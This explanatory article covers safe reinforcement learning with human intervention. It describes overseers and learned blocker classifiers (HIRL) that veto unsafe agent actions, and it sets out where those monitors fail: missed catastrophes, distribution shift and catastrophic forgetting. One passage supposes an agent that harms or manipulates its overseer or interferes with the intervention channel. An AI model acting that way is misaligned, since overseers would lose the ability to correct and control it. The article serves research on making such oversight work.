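# Safe reinforcement learning from human interventions, guidance and parenting-style teaching

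## Why trial-and-error learning needs an overseer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. The system has to make mistakes to learn from them, but some mistakes are unacceptable even once, such as a car hitting a pedestrian during training. Safe reinforcement learning from human intervention is a family of training methods that address this problem by adding an overseer. The overseer is a person, or a program standing in for one, who watches the system learn and can stop an action, take the controls or answer a question before anything irreversible happens.

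### The learning loop

The agent is the system being trained, and the environment is whatever it acts on. For example, a household robot might be learning to carry a full cup from the kitchen to a bedroom, along a landing with an open staircase on its left. At each step the agent observes a state (where the robot is, how fast it is moving, how level the cup is) and chooses an action (forward, left, right or wait). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The designers might give +10 for a delivered cup, −1 for each passing second and −200 for a fall down the stairs. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

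*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) models this loop as a Markov decision process with five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

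The reward for a single step can mislead. Moving onto the landing costs a point like any other second, yet it opens the shortest way to the bedroom. Most algorithms therefore estimate a value function, the total future reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A closely related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected total after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the early breakthroughs in the field, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

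Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the robot has just reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Q-learning is model-free: the agent estimates how much reward its actions will bring but keeps no description of how the world works. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state and can use its predictions to plan.

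An agent improves its estimate of an action's value only by trying that action, so it has to explore. If it always took the best-looking option, it might never discover a better one. The simplest method, as Murphy (2024) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the ε-greedy policy, which takes the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Every action then keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, the robot at the top of the stairs has a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly stepping left and falling on each visit, and about a 92 per cent chance of falling at least once in a hundred visits. Designers can shrink ε as training goes on, but the agent still behaves most randomly at the start, when it knows least.

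### Why a penalty comes too late

The −200 for a fall cannot keep the robot away from the stairs the first time. Before any fall, the estimate for "left" at the top step is still the designers' initial value, say 0, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes that action from the others. The −200 enters the formula only after the robot has reached the bottom. Even then, with α at 0.1, a single fall moves the estimate only from 0 to −20.

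Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) write in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. An agent built on a neural network may learn to avoid other staircases after falling down one, but it still has to fall that first time. It can also forget what it learned. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes a car that learns to avoid people, gathers a long run of safe experience, gradually forgets why it was avoiding them, and has to hit someone again to be reminded.

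The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues use the word for actions that the overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. A car that drives too slowly while learning, or a robot that takes a long route through the living room, is only performing badly, and the overseer can let it continue until it learns better.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show why a cleverer way of exploring would not remove the difficulty. An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Since nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee the good outcome, however intelligent it is. An agent that tries neither has no guarantee of reward either. Most mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms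 avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the agent to its starting position at regular intervals. That assumption fits Atari games well, but not surgery.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment they meet. Such an agent must try everything infinitely often. They proved that it therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer reach the situations that would destroy it, unless the environment guarantees it near-maximal reward forever. Practical systems do not offer such an idealised performance guarantee, so the theorem does not predict what will happen to a household robot. It does show that learning everything by experience conflicts,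 in principle, with surviving.

Learning theory also usually judges an agent by whether its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but one catastrophic step barely changes an average over a million. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead takes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and multiplies these chances together. By this measure, a robot that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps. The paper shows that, in the worst case, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help at a rate that never falls towards zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk,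 compared with the mentor's, goes to zero.

### Why simulation and demonstrations do not remove the problem

Two common precautions give the robot knowledge before it meets a real staircase. The first is to let it fall in a simulator. This can work well, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites drone-racing policies trained in simulation that beat human champions. The paper also explains why good results in simulation don't guarantee safety. A simulator is an approximation, and training can push a policy towards behaviour that scores well only because the approximation is wrong. That behaviour may endanger people nearby once the policy runs on a real machine. Contact and friction are among the things simulators model poorly. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates differences in a robot's geometry, which careful modelling can often reduce,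 from differences in dynamics, such as friction, slack in the gears and delay in the motors, which are harder to remove. For the robot with the cup, the most likely causes of trouble are a wet patch on the floor and a child coming up the stairs. People are especially hard to simulate, and Saunders and colleagues observe that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

The second precaution is to record a person carrying the cup a few hundred times and train a policy to copy the recordings. This policy will start out much safer than a random one. But every recording shows a competent person in the middle of the landing. When the policy makes a small steering error, it arrives somewhere slightly unfamiliar, makes a larger error there, and drifts towards an edge that no recording approached. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift and warn that it can end in catastrophic failure.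 If the designers then improve the policy with reinforcement learning, exploration brings back the original risk. Demonstrations and simulation are still worth using as starting points because they reduce the number of dangerous moments in real training, but neither can be expected to eliminate them.

A model-based agent is a partial exception, because it might infer that a fall is bad from what it has learned on safe ground. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a chemist who avoids a compound that no human has touched. But the inference can be wrong if the model is wrong, so someone still has to check it.

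### Where a human can enter the loop

A person can intervene in this loop at several places, which *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes in a single framework. It treats the agent as a black box, a function L that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The human is a function H that takes any kind of information and returns advice. A protocol program connects both to the environment. It receives the state and reward in the agent's place, can call L and H any number of times, and chooses the action to send to the environment. The program can therefore alter any combination of the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives and the actions that reach the environment.

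In ordinary reinforcement learning, the protocol passes every state and reward to the agent and returns the agent's action, L(s, r). During a takeover, the human steers for a while, so the protocol returns H(s, r) instead, and the human's actions also serve as demonstrations of safe behaviour. Blocking is more selective. If the agent proposes moving left and the overseer sees stairs there, the action never reaches the motors. In Abel and colleagues' example, a small grid with lava pits, the agent then receives its current state again, with a reward of −200 or lower, at least as bad as the reward for entering the lava. The agent cannot tell whether a human or the environment produced this result, so it learns as if it had fallen in. With a plain penalty, it would have to actually fall in to learn this. Saunders and colleagues, who train a classifier to take over the blocking, send a safe action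 to the environment in place of the blocked one.

The overseer does not need to know the task perfectly. Suppose the human's estimate of every Q-value is within β of the truth, and the program blocks any action that the human rates more than 2β below their top-rated action. This rule never blocks the best action, because at worst the human underrates it by β and overrates another by β. Any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. If β is 5, the program may allow an action that is 20 points worse than the best one, but it will block a fall that is 200 points worse. The proof only limits the loss from each choice, so small losses can still add up over a long run. It also assumes that the human's errors are bounded everywhere, including in situations the human has never considered.

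Abel and colleagues tried blocking on Catcher, a simplified relative of the video game Pong, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. An agent trained without blocking eventually learned to keep to the limit, and after 400,000 actions it scored almost as well as the agent trained with blocking, but its total score over the whole period was about five times worse. The overseer was a program that read the paddle's speed directly, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn well under blocking, but not whether a tired human would block as reliably.

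The remaining forms of human input are harder to use when the agent is treated as a black box. An agent that asks before it acts must notice when its surroundings are unfamiliar, and a black box has no way to report that. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an approach loosely modelled on bringing up children, builds the question into the agent, which pauses in unfamiliar territory and offers the human a choice of actions. Frye and Feige suggest that in complex settings the human might see each candidate action as a video forecast. Judging forecasts is another form of input, and it requires a predictive model as well as a person. The overseer looks at where the robot will probably be several steps from now and decides whether to let it go there.

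The overseer can also compare recorded clips of the agent and say which shows better behaviour. These comparisons change what the agent learns and how it acts later. They cannot undo what it did in the clips, so Frye and Feige pair them with questions asked before the agent acts.

### When intervention can protect

Blocks and takeovers prevent harm only if the human recognises the danger, has time to act, and has a safe alternative. Frye and Feige explicitly assume the first condition, since their method is for settings where people already understand what is dangerous. That is true of a parent watching a child near stairs, but fewer people could say which sequence of valve settings will rupture a pipe. Overseeing is at least easier than full instruction because, as Saunders remarks in the *Q&A*, checking that an action is safe is often easier than naming the best one.

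Human reaction time is a harder limit to overcome. Saunders and colleagues rule out tasks that are inherently fast. Designers can slow down an environment that runs on a computer so that the human can keep up, but this also slows the agent's learning, perhaps too much. Physical tasks can seldom be slowed down, and Saunders and colleagues note that safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it hard to spot a fault and react in time.

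The need for a safe substitute when an action is blocked is easy to overlook in gridworlds, where the agent can just stay put. A robot can't do that halfway through a stride, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger. When the overseer is within the agent's reach, Saunders argues that the scheme still works provided that the overseer can block any action that would harm or manipulate them, or interfere with the channel they use to intervene.

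Whether these conditions hold depends heavily on when the decisive error occurs. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can avert it by changing course just beforehand. In their version of Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it can always avoid the zone by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point, however, often can't be prevented by the time the ball passes the paddle, and the mistake that caused it may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Their experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer only had to see trouble coming and press the right key, which took no skill at the games.

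The same staircase can belong to either category. If the robot takes short steps and stops after each one, blocking the step that would take it over the edge is enough to save it. But if it rolls straight towards the edge at 1.5 metres per second, on a polished floor where its brakes can slow it by only half a metre per second each second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop. At ten decisions a second, the last action that could save it comes fifteen decisions before the fall, and an overseer who takes a second to react must see the danger when the robot is still 3.75 metres from the edge. Abel and colleagues draw the same contrast between a slow car, which can brake at the last second, and a fast one, which needs a human to recognise the danger well before the crash.

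In such cases, the overseer has to block an action that looks harmless when it happens. Accelerating along an empty landing is a mistake only because of what lies at the end of it, and to recognize the mistake, the human must predict how the robot, the floor and the agent's next choices will interact. This requires either a real understanding of the environment, which the Pong overseers didn't need, or a forecast good enough to replace it.

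## Training a classifier to block unsafe actions in the human's place

Even when a danger is obvious just beforehand, a person has to be watching to prevent it, and an agent may need 100 million steps to learn a single Atari game, which is too many for anyone to watch. Saunders and colleagues therefore have a human oversee only the start of training. Each block keeps the agent out of trouble and becomes a labelled example for a classifier that later does the blocking. They call the scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and tested it on the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner.

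### From watching to labelling

At each step the human looks at the state s and the action a that the agent proposes. If the action is acceptable, it goes through and the agent receives the usual reward. If it is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward a* earned. Either way, the program stores s, a and a label for whether the human blocked the action. In the Atari experiments this phase lasted 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down and two of the researchers overseeing the agent. They then paused the game, trained the classifier (the blocker) on the stored labels, and let the agent play on at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker screening its actions.

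The human's blocks define what counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to write a definition. This helps when accidents are too varied for hand-written rules, but the blocker also learns the overseer's habits. If the person watching the cup-carrying robot blocks it a metre from the stairs in the morning and 20 centimetres from them after lunch, the classifier receives contradictory labels for the same patch of floor. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues checked the labels by hand, reviewing episodes and looking at individual frames where the blocker disagreed with the human.

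The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images. It takes the screen and the proposed action and returns a score p between 0 and 1. Its view of the game is more detailed than the agent's, at 105 by 80 pixels in colour compared with 42 by 42 in grey for the Pong agent. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds −log p for every catastrophic example and −log(1 − p) for every safe one. Because safe examples vastly outnumber catastrophes, a network can reach a low total loss while doing badly on the rare cases that matter. For the two harder games, the researchers therefore reweighted the examples so that catastrophes as a group counted as much as safe actions as a group. After such reweighting, the score no longer equals the real probability of a catastrophe, so 0.5 has no special meaning as a cut-off.

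More labels do not help if they all come from the same part of the environment. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the agent starts each game on the left. After the human blocked a few of its shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that a human would have had to label for about 70 hours to collect examples under those two. They instead started some episodes with the agent at the centre or right of the screen, and returned to the normal start once the human had finished labelling. This requires an environment that designers can reset at will. Abel and colleagues suggested adding artificial examples, such as real states with a little noise and the same label. Doing so would be easier with a physical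 robot but would add less variety.

### What happens to a blocked action

Ideally the blocker would also learn which safe action the human prefers in each situation. Saunders and colleagues judged that this would complicate the learning problem without changing their conclusions, so they used simpler rules. In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up", which moved away from the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, it removed "fire" from the agent's action, so a command to move left and shoot became a command to move left. Road Runner has no single safe direction, so the agent received the penalty and had to choose again until it picked an action the blocker allowed. The program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so at least one action was always allowed. If every available action is dangerous, this rule allows a catastrophe.

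Simple substitute actions can also work well outside games, though pausing may not. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compared interventions on a robot arm whose control policy stayed fixed. Over 972 paired trials, a learned correction raised task success by 13.5 percentage points, and a scripted retreat under the same monitor raised it by 14.9. In a smaller set of 324 pairs, pausing the arm changed success by less than two points. These figures measure task success rather than accident prevention, but they suggest that designers should try a hand-written retreat before training anything more complex. *UniIntervene* (2026) offers a learned alternative for settings where no single retreat fits every situation. When a risk score crosses a threshold, the system retrieves a promising goal from memory and runs a short sequence of actions towards it. A human is available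 for the cases it cannot resolve.

The agent needs the penalty because the substitute action hides the danger from it. Suppose the robot proposes "left", which would take it off the landing and over the stairs, and the blocker sends "wait" instead. The robot stays where it is and receives −1 for the second that passes. If the learning algorithm credits that −1 to "left", the agent learns that stepping off the landing is no worse than standing still, and it will keep proposing "left".

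How a step is recorded therefore affects what the agent learns. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, examined this for drones whose commands pass through a safety filter, a program that replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's own choices must store the action the agent proposed. Those that can learn from other policies' behaviour may store the substitute instead, as if an expert had chosen it. The best penalty for a drone was proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and corrected commands, so a slightly excessive tilt is penalised far less than a wild one. Pong's few buttons have no comparable measure of difference, and HIRL uses a fixed penalty.

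That sum has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by misbehaving. Saunders and colleagues made it exceed the best total score of an agent without oversight, by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. The margin matters most for an agent they trained for comparison, which was penalized but never blocked and so could otherwise gain from a catastrophe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, some finite penalty is always large enough, and that the size needed depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time that can pass before failure. A long delay can require a much larger penalty. If a reckless route gains a robot 100 points and leads to a fall 200 steps later, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at the moment of the fall counts for only 13 per cent of its size when the robot picks the route. The penalty must therefore be about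 750 points to deter the robot. If a human blocks the first reckless step instead, the penalty comes immediately and anything over 100 points is enough.

Some algorithms cannot use a large penalty. The Space Invaders agent's algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier could never be larger than an ordinary point. Other algorithms keep some randomness in the agent's choices. The Pong and Road Runner agents, for example, received a small bonus for randomness during training. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that when an agent optimises for randomness as well as reward, raising the penalty can bring its behaviour as close to safe as the designers like, but the behaviour remains only approximately safe. In both cases the agent will still propose a catastrophic action from time to time, and the block has to stop it.

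### Setting the threshold

The blocker scores each action, and someone must choose the threshold above which an action is stopped. Missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, because the scheme exists to prevent catastrophes and a false alarm only makes the agent miss an opportunity. Saunders and colleagues therefore start with a very low threshold, accept many false alarms, and gradually raise the threshold until the agent can learn the task.

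In an invented example of the trade-off, a human has labelled 20,000 frames, 120 as catastrophes and 19,880 as safe, and the designers compare two thresholds on them.

| Threshold | Catastrophes blocked | Catastrophes missed | Safe actions blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 114 | 6 | 40 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 120 | 0 | 994 | 95.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all frames classified correctly, is close to useless here because a blocker that never blocked anything would reach 99.4 per cent. Accuracy is better at the higher threshold, but recall and precision are more informative. Recall, the share of catastrophes that the blocker stops, is 95 per cent in the first row and 100 per cent in the second. Precision, the share of blocks that were justified, is 74 per cent in the first row and only 11 per cent in the second. HIRL prioritises recall, which lowers precision.

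The effect of the 994 false alarms, which affect one safe action in twenty, depends on where they occur. If they are scattered over the whole house, the robot will find its way around them. If they are all on the landing, the robot is penalized every time it tries to reach the bedroom, and it learns to stay in the kitchen. Raising the threshold to 0.1 might unblock the landing while still blocking all 120 catastrophes. But if the landing is only unblocked at 0.2 and three catastrophes score 0.15, no threshold both unblocks the landing and blocks every catastrophe, so the designers need more labels or a better classifier. Saunders and colleagues found the simple procedure sufficient for their games.

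For learning alone, the priorities are reversed, and false alarms do more harm than misses. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an agent that receives a reward of −1 whenever someone intervenes, which also ends the episode. If the overseer misses some share of cases, the expected penalty shrinks by that share, and the agent still learns in the right direction. A false alarm ends the episode early, so the agent never meets what would have come later. At a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per step, 87 per cent of 200-step episodes would contain one. HIRL blocks do not end the episode, so its agents can tolerate more false alarms, but a designer who watches only the learning curve will be tempted to set the blocking threshold too high.

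A single threshold chosen after training is also a crude way to control timing. *StepSafe* (2026), a recent monitor for software agents, builds timing into training. The monitor judges each action of a recorded run in order, before and after execution, and receives no credit for preventing harm once the harm has occurred. The training program also logs the monitor's false alarms by the type of failure reported.

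### When the human may leave

In a small world with a finite number of states, the human can stop quite early. Abel and colleagues describe a program that keeps a table of blocked actions. Once the agent has tried each catastrophic action once, the program can block them all without the human. A video game or a house has far too many states for a table, so HIRL needs a classifier that generalises. The human stays until the classifier performs well on labelled examples held out from its training.

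When catastrophes are rare, it is hard to show that a blocker performs well. If the designers in the invented example hold out a fifth of their data, the test set contains only 24 catastrophes. A blocker that misses one catastrophe in ten would still have about an 8 per cent chance of catching all 24.

A statistical method called conformal prediction can limit the miss rate. Suppose the designers have 120 catastrophes that the blocker never trained on, and they set the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the next catastrophe comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 121 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is at most 1 in 121, or 0.8 per cent. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to tune robot warning systems, and needs only about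 1/ε examples for a miss rate of ε. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cases where a person watches a robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe. In one simulation, a drone crashed in 52 per cent of its flights. With a warning system that used 25 of those crashes as data and had a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, the drone had no collisions in 50 test flights.

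The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A miss rate of 0.8 per cent still means about eight catastrophes in every thousand attempts. More seriously, Feldman and colleagues assume that the robot's policy stays the same, and so that future dangers resemble past ones. A HIRL agent keeps changing its policy, and as it improves, it moves further from the situations in which the human labelled its actions. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this distribution shift and suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling. Saunders adds in the *Q&A with William Saunders* that a full handover may be impossible in many domains, because the agent meets some situations only late in training. The human would then have to watch throughout, or another program would have to recognise new situations and call the human back.

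### Why the blocker stays on

In HIRL the blocker checks every action for the rest of training, even after the agent has stopped attempting unsafe ones. This guards against the forgetting described earlier, which Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) observed even in toy problems in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They add a second network that predicts how close a catastrophe is and lowers the agent's value estimates accordingly. This makes dangerous actions less attractive to the agent, whereas the HIRL blocker stops them. The blocker also keeps what it learned, because nobody retrains it after the handover.

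A second reason to keep the blocker is that an agent always trained behind a filter may come to depend on it, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn, and may perform badly or dangerously without it. Penalties reduce this dependence but do not rule it out. In the *Q&A*, Saunders hopes that the agent will eventually stop proposing blocked actions and be safe to deploy. That is a reasonable goal, but the procedure does not guarantee it, so it is safer to deploy the agent and the blocker together.

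Filtering actions need not reduce the agent's performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained and deployed behind the same perfect filter can reach the same long-run reward as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the system out of the set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and leaves every other action alone. For the robot rolling along a polished landing, such a filter would act while there was still room to brake. A learned blocker, by contrast, misses some dangerous actions and stops some harmless ones. The theorem is still a useful guide, because it shows that a loss of performance comes from the filter's false alarms and not from filtering itself. That is a reason to raise the threshold as far as safety allows and to devote more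 labels to borderline cases.

### High recall, and catastrophes all the same

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) asked whether a blocker could learn from fewer labels if a different kind of agent generated them. Their main test was Island Navigation, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The agent sees the grid as a 32-by-32-pixel image. A person watched through a web page and blocked unsafe moves, and the agent then had to choose another move.

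The researchers compared two agents. One was model-free and learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely. The other, a hybrid, explored at random for 50 episodes to learn how the environment responds, then used that knowledge to plan for 150 episodes. To choose each move, it generated random sequences of moves, predicted the result of each sequence and carried out the first move of the best one. Its successful runs then served as a starting point for 1,000 episodes of REINFORCE. The researchers trained blockers on different amounts of data from each source and tested them on held-out examples.

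| Labelled steps | Model-based data: accuracy / precision / recall | Model-free data: accuracy / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% / 69.4% / 100% | 57% / 53% / 98% |
| 750 | 85% / 80% / 92% | 55% / 52% / 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% / 81% / 100% | 78% / 70% / 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 86% / 78% / 100% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that model-based data gives higher accuracy and, on average, higher recall. Their figures support the first claim, with an average accuracy gap of 19 percentage points, but not the second, since recall averages 98 per cent for the model-based blockers and 98.5 per cent for the model-free ones. The model-based blockers are more accurate because they raise fewer false alarms. The figures also imply that nearly half of the test examples were catastrophes, so a blocker that stopped every move would have had perfect recall and nearly 50 per cent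 accuracy. The model-free blocker with 750 steps came close to this, since it must have stopped almost nine in ten safe moves.

Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better spread of training data, because the model-free agent explores less randomly than the hybrid agent. This explanation seems plausible, but the improvement may have little to do with the hybrid agent's model. In their full training schedule, the human labelled only the first 25 episodes, and the hybrid agent moved at random during those. A model-free agent that began with a random walk might produce equally good training data.

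The more important result came from using the 1,000-step blockers and counting catastrophes throughout training. Another, simpler experiment used a four-by-four grid with a fire to avoid.

| Agent | Island Navigation: without / with blocker | Four-by-four grid: without / with blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 188 / 157 | 162 / 54 |
| Hybrid | 100 / 22 | 49 / 7 |

The model-free blocker stopped 96 per cent of catastrophes in held-out data from Island Navigation, but reduced them by only 16 per cent in use. The hybrid's blocker missed none in its test, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times.

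Part of the gap may arise because recall is measured per attempt, and a blocked agent survives to try again, so one episode can contain many attempts. At a miss rate of 4 per cent, 157 catastrophes would take about 3,900 attempts, or a little over three in each of the 1,200 episodes. That is conceivable for an agent that has little reason to stop trying, but Prakash and colleagues do not report whether a blocked move carried a penalty, or how many moves the blocker stopped. A blocker with a true recall of 100 per cent, however, would stop every attempt, so the hybrid's 22 catastrophes mean that its blocker missed some situations that the test had covered too thinly or not at all.

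Distribution shift is the most likely cause. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) quantifies its effect on policies copied from demonstrations. A classifier with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it can make up to 100 mistakes in 100 steps instead of one. The formula does not apply directly to a blocker, which only vetoes actions, but a blocker also has to judge states that its labels never covered, because the agent keeps changing after the human leaves.

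A small grid makes this worse. The blocker is fixed, so if it wrongly allows "left" on one shoreline square, it will do so every time the agent stands there. The held-out test counts that square only as often as it appeared under human supervision, perhaps once or never, while the agent may return to it in a hundred later episodes. False alarms could add to the damage. An agent that must choose again after each block can find two of its safe moves wrongly blocked, making it more likely to pick the one dangerous move that the blocker allows. On the test data, the model-free blocker stopped about two in five safe moves and the hybrid's stopped about one in five, which fits the difference in results but does not prove the cause.

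The experiment also does not show how much of the hybrid agent's success came from its blocker. The hybrid agent was already safer without one, and Prakash and colleagues never paired the model-free agent with the blocker trained on model-based data. They do not report how many times they repeated each run, so chance may account for some of the differences. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to swap the blockers between the agents and log every catastrophic move each agent proposed, including those the blocker stopped.

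## What learned blockers prevented and where they failed

Saunders and colleagues made both checks in Pong. They paired one blocker with several agents, and they counted the catastrophic actions an agent attempted as well as those it carried out. The results help explain why their method worked completely in two Atari games and only partly in a third.

### Results in three games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game. In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats seed while a coyote chases it, and the forbidden outcome was losing a life on the first level. The bird mostly dies by touching the coyote, but it can easily escape by running away. After 4.5 hours of human oversight, the blocker screened each agent's actions for the rest of its training.

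| Game | Forbidden outcome | Without oversight | With HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Road Runner | Bird dies on the first level | More than 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The remaining death rate in Road Runner is 50 times lower than the original, but it is still one death per 10,000 frames. Over 16 million frames, the agent would die about 1,600 times instead of 80,000. The two zero counts are much more encouraging, although a count of zero in one experiment cannot prove that the true rate is zero.

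The Pong count without oversight makes the agent look worse than it was, because the ordinary game gives it no reason to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone. The other two games do give agents a reason to avoid the forbidden outcome, but the agents never became good enough to learn to avoid it.

The researchers saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, even though it made the controls inconsistent. For example, when the Pong agent presses "down" near the forbidden zone, its paddle moves up. The HIRL agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties and reached much higher scores.

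The choice of catastrophes also favoured the method. All three can happen from the start of a game, so the human saw examples within the first few hours.

### Why penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes

The penalty-only agent started out like the others, with a human blocking its catastrophic actions. After that, it received a penalty for every catastrophe but was no longer blocked. It was bound to cause some catastrophes at first, but in Pong and Road Runner the penalty outweighed any possible gain, so a good learner should soon have stopped causing them. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

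Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone after it had mastered Pong. The blocker stopped every attempt, but with penalties alone, each could have been a catastrophe. The agent made about one attempt every 100,000 frames, or one every hundred games.

There were two likely causes. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally press the wrong button by chance, or it might keep forgetting that the zone is bad. The researchers removed the randomness by making the agent always take the most probable action, and ruled out forgetting by setting the learning rate to zero, which freezes the agent's network.

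| How the agent chose actions | Network | Attempts per game (standard error) | About one attempt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Still learning | 0.012 (0.004) | 83 games |
| Always the most probable action | Still learning | 0.079 (0.017) | 13 games |
| Partly at random | Frozen | 0.003 (0.001) | 333 games |
| Always the most probable action | Frozen | 0 (0) | No attempts |

Removing the randomness did not help while the network was still learning. In fact, attempts became more than six times as frequent. Freezing the network cut attempts by three quarters when the agent still chose partly at random, and to zero when it did not. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the problem is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it learns from new data. (The word "catastrophic" here describes how badly the network forgets, and has nothing to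 do with accidents.)

Forgetting happens because a single set of weights controls the agent's behaviour everywhere on the screen. The Pong agent updates those weights every 20 steps, using its most recent experience. Once it has learned to stay out of the zone, it stops receiving penalties, and all its new experience is about hitting the ball. The updates that improve its returns also change its behaviour near the bottom of the screen, and no new penalty corrects the change. Eventually the agent tries the forbidden move again, receives a penalty and learns to avoid it again. The researchers found that long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

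Some randomness may even help the agent remember to avoid the forbidden move. Once the probability of that move reaches a few per cent, an agent that chooses partly at random will soon try it and receive a penalty. An agent that always takes the most probable action receives no such penalty until the forbidden move becomes the most probable, and then it attempts the move every time. This is one plausible explanation for the rise to 0.079.

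Freezing the network during training isn't a good way to prevent forgetting, because it also stops the agent from learning the game. It also preserves the network's current faults. If the researchers had frozen it when the forbidden move had a probability of 0.3, the agent would have kept trying that move. A blocker deals with forgetting better because the agent gets its reminder without causing a catastrophe.

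This test covered only Pong, and the agents trained with penalties alone may have had other problems in the other two games. The Space Invaders agent still took a random action 1% of the time late in training, so it was likely to shoot a barrier eventually. The Road Runner agent sometimes got stuck dying quickly and collecting large penalties.

More recent experiments also suggest that reward signals are a poor substitute for stopping an action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. An unshielded agent scored reasonably well but broke the safety rule throughout training. Agents with a shield, a filter computed from a model of the grid, broke it only a few times. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) used a filter that corrects an agent's movements when it comes too close to an obstacle. When the filter gave the agent only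 a reward signal, the agent learned neither to reach its goal nor to avoid the obstacle.

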